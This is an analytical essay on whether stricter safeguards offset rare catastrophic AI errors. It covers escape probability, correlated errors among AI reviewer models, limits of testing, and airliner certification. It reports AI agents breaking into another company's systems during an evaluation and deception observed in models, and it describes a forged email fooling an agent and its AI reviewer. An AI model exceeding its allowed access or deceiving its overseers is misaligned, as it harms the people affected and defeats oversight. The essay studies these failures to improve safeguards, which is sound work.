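# Whether stronger safeguards in high-stakes settings make up for the AI errors that escape correction

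## Why the worst AI errors may escape correction, and the reply from extra caution

AI systems make mistakes constantly, and people correct most of them. Writers on AI safety disagree about how far this success extends to the rare mistakes that could do enormous harm. Some argue that a catastrophe is by definition a mistake nobody corrected in time, so a good record with small errors offers little reassurance. Others answer that people take far more care when far more is at stake, so they work hardest to correct the worst errors.

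Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its accounts. The agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks step by step, using real tools such as an email account and a bank login. It bills a customer $500 instead of $50 because of an error in the order form. The customer complains, a clerk checks the order, and the company refunds the difference. A month later the agent reads an email that seems to come from a supplier, accepts the new bank details in it and sends $4 million to a thief. Nobody notices until the supplier asks for its money five weeks later, and by then the thief has emptied the account. The agent made much the same mistake both times, relying on a document that was wrong, but the company could undo only the first.

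The $450 invoice overcharge is a typical error, the common kind that does limited harm and that people can usually notice and undo. The $4 million payment belongs to the catastrophic tail, the rare and extreme errors, one of which can outweigh all the ordinary ones together. It would take almost 9,000 such overcharges to equal that payment.

### Which errors get through

To correct an error, somebody has to notice it, and then somebody has to undo it or stop it before it does harm. If *d* is the chance that somebody notices the error, and *r* is the chance that it can still be undone or stopped at that point, the chance of correction is *d* × *r*. The error's escape probability, the chance that it does its harm anyway, is 1 − *d* × *r*.

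Suppose the company above notices 95% of its wrong invoices and, eventually, 95% of its wrong payments. It can refund every wrong invoice it notices, so only 5% escape correction. But it can recover only one in ten of the wrong payments it notices, so about 90% of those errors escape (1 − 0.95 × 0.1). A manager who tracked only the share of errors noticed would see no difference between invoices and payments.

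Suppose 1,000 errors are subject to the same checks. Of these, 990 are of a familiar kind that the checks stop 99 times in 100, and 10 are of an odd kind that the checks stop one time in ten. About 10 familiar errors and 9 odd ones get through, so the odd kind makes up 1% of all the errors but nearly half of those that do harm. Catastrophes come only from errors that escape correction, so they over-represent the kinds that correction handles badly (selection into the tail). A company can't conclude that its checks work by studying the mistakes it caught, because that sample leaves out the errors that got through.

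Selection alone doesn't prove that the unusual errors that escape correction are also the worst ones. That would require the features that make an error hard to correct to occur alongside those that make it harmful, which is often plausible. An action that finishes in seconds leaves nobody time to step in. A silent error gives nobody a reason to look. An overcharged customer is likely to check the invoice and complain, whereas a payment to a thief looks like a settled bill, and the thief has reason to keep quiet. Some actions also can't be undone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give the example of developers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

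If 10,000 companies run the same AI agent, one well-made forged email may work on all of them in the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. The same email may also get past a second copy of the model set up to review the first.

However, larger errors can be easier to notice. A $4 million transfer stands out more than a $450 overcharge, and banks and auditors look hardest at the largest sums. Also, an error that somebody stops in the first hour is recorded as small, however bad it might have become, so the recorded disasters will always be errors that escaped correction, even in a field with superb safeguards. A fair comparison would group errors by the harm they *could* have done and measure the share of each group that escaped correction. The argument from selection gives a reason to worry about that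 share for the worst group, but it can't establish what the share is.

### The reply

The reply is that society checks dangerous tasks more strictly than routine ones such as invoicing. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make this argument most fully in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may well transform society but will do so slowly, through new products, changed habits and amended laws.

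Narayanan and Kapoor begin with how slowly organisations adopt AI where mistakes are costly. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression with a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate what it will meet in use. Their cautionary example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. They conclude that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already hold in highly consequential tasks.

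Regulators enforce many of those limits. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new rules to follow when new dangers appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it. But the curbs came after the crash, and this approach works only if the first failure leaves everybody able to learn from it.

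Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system will have had to perform reliably in less critical work long before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and they would never give it more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, so it doesn't depend on foresight or luck.

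"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will be the main reason people keep control of AI systems, with regulation in support, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense."

The position is stronger than a bare appeal to "keeping a human in the loop", which Narayanan and Kapoor treat with some scepticism. If a person has to approve every action, they say, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe product. They put more trust in controls between full autonomy and full approval. Auditors can examine a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring software can call a person in when the system behaves unexpectedly. Designers can make a system fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions, give it access only to what its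 job requires, and make its actions reversible. In the formula above, audits and monitoring raise *d*, and reversible design raises *r*. Restricted access caps the damage a single error can do. If the accounts agent had been unable to pay more than $10,000 to a new bank account, the forged email would have cost the company $10,000.

A good record in less critical work is some evidence of safety, but less than the reply needs. If the agent has handled 10,000 invoices without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes on similar invoices is below about 3 in 10,000. That is decent assurance about invoices, but very little about payments if no thief happened to write during the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected conversations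 to last more than a handful of turns. They add that, fortunately, the stakes there were low. The harder case is a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address during development and throughout deployment, partly with the help of other AI systems.

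### The exceptions, and a partial retreat

Narayanan and Kapoor list circumstances in which their optimism about accidents might be wrong. The first is an arms race, in which companies or governments deploy ever more powerful AI with inadequate oversight because careful ones lose out to reckless ones. They acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, including in steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. They argue that these races resulted from a market failure, in which companies could push the cost of accidents onto workers and customers, who could not easily judge safety, and that the races stopped once regulation made companies bear that cost. They think safety and commercial success already go together in self-driving cars.

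Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a counterexample. Social media companies raced to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators acted slowly, and market forces arguably failed to align revenue with social benefit. They explain the difference partly by attribution. Investigators can usually trace a vehicle crash to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers are still arguing about whether feeds caused particular harms years later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to be like transport and some like social media. This narrows the reply considerably, because silent harms are among those that selection into the tail should make us worry about.

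A second exception is a company big enough to take civilisation down with it. A careless company normally goes out of business, which removes the danger, but that is no remedy when the failure is so destructive. The essay's example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, and they recommend decentralisation and resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They also consider an obscure deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself, but they classify that case as misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user), which they call by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics,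 so their reply does not cover one of the areas where an error could kill the most people.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their position slightly. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, summarized the thesis: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A year later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in.

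They don't think the framework has been refuted. They point out that the agents' behaviour came to light while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and that the public reaction was fierce. They see this as what gradual progress should look like, with early failures giving warning of later ones. That may be right, but the original reply relied on companies being careful by default where the stakes are high, and they now say they overestimated how careful companies would be.

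### Why care should rise with the stakes

The Learned Hand rule in law gives a general reason to expect more care where more can go wrong. It is named after the American judge who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to look after it. Under his rule, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

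Suppose an employee can check the accounts agent's work by phoning the other party to confirm the details, and that each call costs $20 and always catches the error. If one invoice in 100 is wrong and each error costs $50, the expected loss is 50 cents per invoice, so the call isn't worth making. If one large payment in 10,000 goes to a thief and each theft costs $4 million, the expected loss is $400 per payment, so the company should make the call. The payment error is a hundred times rarer but justifies far more checking. The Privy Council in London reasoned similarly in a 1966 ruling on ships damaged at a Sydney dock, holding that a reasonable person guards even against a very small chance of harm if the harm would be great enough.

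A company that pays for its own accidents has a selfish reason to take every precaution that passes the test, so this can work without altruism. If the company hasn't done the calculation, an insurer can supply the reason. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin says that insurers apply the formula through their premiums, since a client will adopt a safety measure that costs less than the premium it saves.

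The incentive weakens as the possible loss grows beyond what the party making the decision can pay. Suppose the mistake in the example would instead do $4 billion of damage to other people, while the company owns only $4 million. A court can't take more than the company has, so the company would still calculate $400 per payment, although the true figure is $400,000. Kolt (2024) sees this problem in leading AI laboratories, which he thinks underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause.

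Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this point in another essay from their newsletter, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). They write that economic incentives have kept the expected losses from everyday cyberattacks manageable, but that markets are "notoriously bad" at pricing tail risks and harms to third parties. The insurance market Lloyd's has said that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it doesn't cover severe state-backed attacks. Governments haven't reliably guarded against such risks either. In 2019, before COVID, a report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year for most countries. That spending looks easily justified by the Hand rule, but governments mostly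 didn't make it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar reluctance to invest in resilience against AI risks.

The rule also assumes that somebody can estimate its terms, which Htin doubts for AI. If a hospital buys a program because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor can't verify each result by eye, and the burden *B* of requiring that check becomes practically infinite. The probability *P* is hard to estimate without a shared record of failures, so he wants companies to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. *P* is even harder to estimate for tail events, since an event that has never happened leaves no frequency to measure.

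So the Hand rule gives good reason to expect care to rise with the stakes, as long as the decision-maker bears the loss and can roughly estimate it. The rule doesn't settle whether care rises enough, which depends on whether the probability of an error escaping correction falls as fast as the possible harm grows.

### Three safeguards and what wears them down

The extra care in the reply consists of several safeguards scaled to stakes, meaning that people make them stricter as the possible harm grows or becomes harder to undo. Review means that a person or a separate program examines an action before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Regulation means that a public authority sets conditions on a use and can punish those who ignore them, for instance by withdrawing a licence. Slower deployment means that an organisation starts with few users, few copies or easy conditions and expands only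 as the results come in. Review can catch a single bad payment, which slower deployment can't do, but slower deployment offers the best protection against a flaw that every copy shares, because fewer copies are in use when the flaw shows up. Regulation can force an unwilling company to keep the other two safeguards.

Competitive pressure threatens review and slow deployment most directly, because rivals without these safeguards can move faster or sell more cheaply, which gives developers an incentive to drop or shorten them. Bengio and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. This counts against the reply, since it suggests that careful practice may be available and still go unused. They also report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents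 have been holding back their adoption, which supports the reply.

Automation creep, the gradual loss of human checks as people grow used to a system that is usually right, is harder to see. Htin describes two habits of mind behind it. People over-trust an automated recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In a simulated fire in 2016, participants ignored a clearly marked exit to follow a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier. People also lose the ability to spot anomalies when their job is only to watch. In Htin's example, the Sriwijaya Air crash of 2021, the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes while the autothrottle was malfunctioning. A good safety record can therefore weaken review, since a clerk who has approved 5,000 correct payments in a row will probably not read the next one closely.

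Another difficulty is novel deployments, meaning uses of AI that no existing rule, reviewer or approval process was designed for. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI will create tasks nobody has yet envisioned, that regulators may put these in the wrong category in advance, and that tasks within one "high-risk" field can differ more in danger than the fields differ from each other. They even agree that precautionary approaches suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to establish before deployment. That is a sensible argument for resilience, but it is in tension with the reply from extra caution, since nobody can scale a safeguard to stakes that nobody has identified. In April 2025 they wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. By July 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing a sharp rise in the deployment of AI agents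 through 2025 and into 2026, with growing autonomy, while the means of governing them were only beginning to emerge. Many of those agents surely do harmless work, but an agent that starts on invoices can later be given a bank login.

Industries have different records on whether their safeguards keep ahead of the pressures that weaken them. The industries behind airliners, nuclear power, robotaxis, medical AI, coding agents and the most advanced AI models have each had to grade dangers and guard against them. Four questions help assess how well the reply from extra caution holds in each case.

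1. Did anyone recognise the stakes in advance? If a regulator or company classed a dangerous function as a minor one, the extra safeguards never applied to it.
2. Did scrutiny actually rise with the stakes? A high-risk label may bring independent tests and real delays, or mainly more paperwork.
3. Did the extra scrutiny catch more of the severe errors? Reviewers can spend ten times as long on a system and still share its designers' blind spot.
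4. Did the scrutiny last, once the system had a good record and competitors were catching up?

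## How much stronger safeguards must be as stakes rise

Even if safeguards stop severe errors as reliably as trivial ones, most of the harm can still come from catastrophic errors. Safeguards provide a *weak offset* if severe errors are no more likely to escape correction than typical ones. They provide a *full offset* if, as severity increases, the probability of escape falls fast enough that expected harm doesn't increase too. Expected harm at a given severity is the number of errors per year, multiplied by the share that escape and the harm each one does.

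### Irreversible errors start from behind

Suppose a check before each action catches 80% of errors, and people later reverse 90% of the errors that get past it. Out of 1,000 errors, the check misses 200, people reverse 180 of those, and the other 20 cause harm, so the escape probability is 2%. If nobody can reverse the actions, all 200 cause harm and the escape probability is 20%, even though the check catches the same share of errors.

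To reduce the share of irreversible errors that escape to 2%, the company must improve the check to catch 98% of them. The check would then miss 20 errors in 1,000 instead of 200, a tenfold improvement that achieves only a weak offset. A safety team could truthfully report that its check on irreversible actions had become five times better, catching 96% of errors, while those errors still escaped twice as often as reversible ones.

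Making an action reversible may be easier than building a stricter check. For example, a bank can hold large transfers for 24 hours so that there is time to cancel them, which probably costs less than building a check that misses only one error in 50.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Each year, an industry's AI systems make 10,000 errors that would each do 1 unit of harm if they escaped correction, 100 errors that would each do 1,000 units, and one error that would do 1,000,000 units.

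| Harm per error | Errors per year | Expected harm if 10% escape in every class | Escape probability that gives a full offset | Expected harm with a full offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If every error has a 10% chance of escaping correction, the industry has a weak offset, but the single worst error accounts for 90% of the expected harm. This would be hard to see from the incident log, which in a typical year would list about 1,000 small incidents, ten serious ones and no catastrophe.

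With escape probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, expected harm is 1,000 in every class, so the stronger safeguards fully offset the higher stakes. If the escape probability for the worst class rises from 0.1% to 1%, its expected harm rises to 10,000, five times that of the other two classes combined, even though catastrophic errors are still only a tenth as likely to escape as ordinary ones.

The general rule is that when harm rises *k*-fold, the errors' rarity multiplied by the improvement in escape probability must reach *k*. If *n* is the number of errors in a class, *e* their escape probability and *h* the harm each does, moving from class 1 to a worse class 2 requires

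(*n*₁ / *n*₂) × (*e*₁ / *e*₂) ≥ *h*₂ / *h*₁ = *k*.

In the example, each class of error is 1,000 times as harmful as the one before and 100 times rarer, so the escape probability has to fall tenfold at each step. If errors became 1,000 times rarer at each step, a uniform escape probability of 10% would be enough. If they became only ten times rarer, the escape probability would have to fall a hundredfold. The argument that extra caution makes up for escaped errors therefore depends heavily on how rare severe errors are before anyone checks for them, which is hard to know for a new technology.

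Safeguards must be stronger still when errors are irreversible. Suppose a check beforehand misses one in five ordinary errors and people later reverse 90% of those, so 2% escape. Suppose also that a class of irreversible errors is 1,000 times worse and 100 times rarer. To fully offset the higher stakes, safeguards can let at most 0.2% of these severe errors escape. Since nobody can reverse them later, the check beforehand can miss only one in 500, a hundredfold improvement on one in five.

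### When checks fail together

Engineers usually reach very low escape probabilities by combining several checks. If three mediocre checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). That would give a full offset for the worst class in the example.

A common-cause failure, such as the loss of backup power at the Fukushima nuclear plant in the 2011 tsunami, makes this calculation too optimistic. Suppose 5% of each check's misses are common to all three. Out of 10,000 errors, each check misses 1,000, including the same 50. Each check's other 950 misses fall at random among the remaining 9,950 errors, so about nine more errors get past all three by coincidence. In total, about 59 errors (0.6%) get through instead of ten. In the worked example, expected harm in the worst class would rise from 1,000 to about 5,900.

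A fourth check with the same blind spot would cut the 59 only to 51, and no number of further checks could bring it below 50. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general formula. If π is the probability that an error defeats every check, and α is the probability that a single check misses any other error, then *m* checks all fail with probability π + (1 − π)α^*m*. Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged. After the first few checks, money is better spent on finding the shared blind spot than on another reviewer.

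The same problem applies to methods for making AI systems themselves safe. Researchers increasingly plan to combine several of these methods so that one still works if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven ways of failing, and notes that if every method failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

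### How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

When companies add a reviewer today, they often use another AI model, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Buying the second model from a different developer seems to reduce shared blind spots less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

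In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When they had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, which means a reviewer with this bias is most lenient with the errors it is least able to detect.

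Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

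For comparison, the correlation between the three checks in the invented example is only about 0.05. If a correlation of 0.56 came entirely from shared blind spots, three checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss almost 6%. The second and third checks would catch only about two-fifths of the errors that the first missed.

Adding more AI judges to a panel gives little extra protection when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2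 independent judges, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on similar tasks and found that they were still equivalent to only about two independent judges.

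People also make the same mistakes, though apparently less often than models do. Kohli roughly estimates that human panels supply about twice as many independent votes as the models did. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong official answers in the tests, since every good model will be marked wrong on those questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in numerical estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as suspect, but removing them barely changed the errors that the models had in common. Wrong official answers could matter more for the models that Hossain and colleagues tested, because those models made few mistakes. None of these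 tests involved reviewing a dangerous action, so the exact correlations may not carry over to that task.

Measuring pairs of reviewers can make a whole panel look safer than it is. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the mathematical point doesn't depend on it. With three or more reviewers, two panels can have identical correlations between every pair and still differ in how often everyone fails at once.

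High confidence doesn't protect against errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that one grading model had confidently gotten wrong. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, although only about 121 repeats were expected.

Extra AI review is still useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a classic 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed an entry test. Across a million test inputs, two or more of these programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. But when three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. That threefold improvement is well worth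 having, although the average would have fallen below one if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents used.

A model can catch most of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed code they had written that contained proven security flaws, and they flagged 70 of 89 cases. They still missed about a fifth, and fully offsetting the worst errors may require a check that misses only one in 500.

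Choosing reviewers that make different errors helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of top models and weaker, openly available ones were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five weaker models to six top ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes instead of 1.9, although on one of the two datasets a majority vote of three top models alone was still the most accurate. Li and colleagues improved both the independence and the accuracy of small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes, a gain that a company would miss if it chose reviewers for accuracy alone.

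### What a clean record can prove

The limit of 3 in 10,000 on the accounts agent's rate of serious mistakes, after it handled 10,000 invoices without one, comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a system that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials don't prove that it is.

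Each program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed all 200 of its entry tests, which showed only that its failure rate was probably below 1.5%, or 15,000 per million. The average program went on to fail 387 times per million, far too rarely for 200 tests to detect reliably.

In the worked example, it would take 3,000 of the worst errors, with none escaping, to show that fewer than 0.1% escape. The industry makes one such error a year, so this would take 3,000 years. Likewise, showing that airliners meet the standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

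Waiting for a catastrophe is also a poor way to find out that safeguards have weakened. If the share of the worst errors that escape correction rose from 0.1% to 1%, the expected harm from those errors would rise tenfold. But the industry's chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe would fall only from 98% to 82%, so most likely nobody would know that the risk had grown.

A company can collect evidence faster by staging situations that could cause errors. For example, it could send its accounts agent 3,000 forged emails and count the payments that go through. This is a good idea as long as the forgeries resemble what a real thief would send.

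The rule assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, which is why the agent's clean record on invoices was such weak evidence about its payments. Chen tested models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong, which put the rate of total failure below about 3%. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers. All the models failed on the same ten questions, almost 13%. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, since when dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by chance. AI judges graded the written answers, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the 3% limit did not hold after a small change in format.

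Longer testing also keeps turning up new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sorted failures in records of AI agents' work into categories. As the tests went on, the chance of meeting a new category fell only from about 15% to just under 10%. Better statistics can make these estimates more precise, but they can't provide the missing cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical limits on what an AI agent is likely to achieve in a given number of attempts, warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including that results transfer from the test to real use.

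### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that people know which class an error belongs to before it happens. If one in ten of the worst errors looks routine and goes through the ordinary checks, where 10% escape, the probability that one of the worst errors escapes rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Expected harm rises from 1,000 to almost 11,000, even though the special safeguards still miss only 0.1% of the errors that reach them.

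It also gives each error a fixed chance of escaping, which suits accidents better than attacks. A thief who sends 1,000 different forged emails, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

A full offset also doesn't account for growth in AI use, because it compares classes of error with one another and doesn't limit the total. If the industry uses AI ten times as much and makes ten times as many errors, the offset is still full, but a catastrophe happens about once a century instead of once every thousand years.

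The model covers only escapes, so it leaves out safeguards such as a spending limit on the accounts agent. Cutting the worst possible loss tenfold reduces expected harm as much as making the checks ten times better, and it is often easier to verify. Strict safeguards also have drawbacks, such as late payments or a useful treatment reaching patients a year later.

Finally, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million units has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 1,000. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a large insurer, which can spread the loss over many years and clients. It is much less reasonable if the loss would bankrupt the company or kill a great many people, because nobody could make up for it later. For harms like those, safeguards must at least fully offset the higher stakes.

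## Airliner certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulations come close to requiring a full offset. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its maker must work out the effects of each system failure, grade its severity, and show that the worst failures are extremely rare. Flying has become very safe under these rules. But in 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard, after a malfunction that Boeing had graded as less severe than it was.

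### How severity sets the standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart sort failures into four main classes, each with its own limit on the average rate of failure per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours |
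| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion hours |

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. When regulators devised it, airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours.

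The limits allow each class of failure to happen only a hundredth as often as the class before it. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, the limits allow the same expected number of deaths from each, two per 10 million flight hours, so the stricter limit fully offsets the greater harm, at least on paper.

A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A maker who believes a sensor fails only once in 10 billion hours still can't let the aircraft's survival depend on that sensor alone. This protects passengers when the maker's estimate is wrong.

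### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

Valves and sensors wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong. The only direct way to measure its failure rate is therefore to run it for a long time in realistic conditions. Under the rule of three, testing software against a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

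Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write versions of the same program and multiplying the versions' failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as confirming the final failure rate directly.

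In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how much confidence a clean record can give. If an engineer starts with no view about a program's failure rate, and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 10,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in 100,000. An engineer who claims more than this needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found none strong enough to support a figure like one in a billion.

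Regulators therefore require a stricter development process for software in higher severity classes, rather than proof of its failure rate. Under the industry's main standard, DO-178C, developers must meet 62 objectives for software whose failure would be major, and someone independent must check five of them. For software whose failure would be catastrophic, they must meet 71, with 30 checked independently. Nobody has shown that meeting all 71 produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators also rely on backup systems, flight tests and experience with earlier aircraft.

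Most of this extra protection depends on how the failure is classified. If a maker classifies a catastrophic failure as "major", the ban on single points of failure no longer applies, and developers can use a less demanding process.

### The safety record

*Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, excluding deaths from COVID caught on board. That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, and the second period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

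The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one for every 5.8 million. A single crash can greatly change the yearly death toll. In June 2025 an Air India crash killed 260 people, more than died aboard all flights in the association's 2024 count.

Better training, navigation and weather forecasting also made flying safer, so severity classes don't explain all of the improvement. The safety record also can't confirm that each type of catastrophic failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly three billion hours. Still, the airliner safety record is the best evidence from any industry that strict safeguards can keep severe errors rare for decades.

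### How the 737 MAX crashed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them differently, and in some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

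The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots could stop or reverse its commands with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

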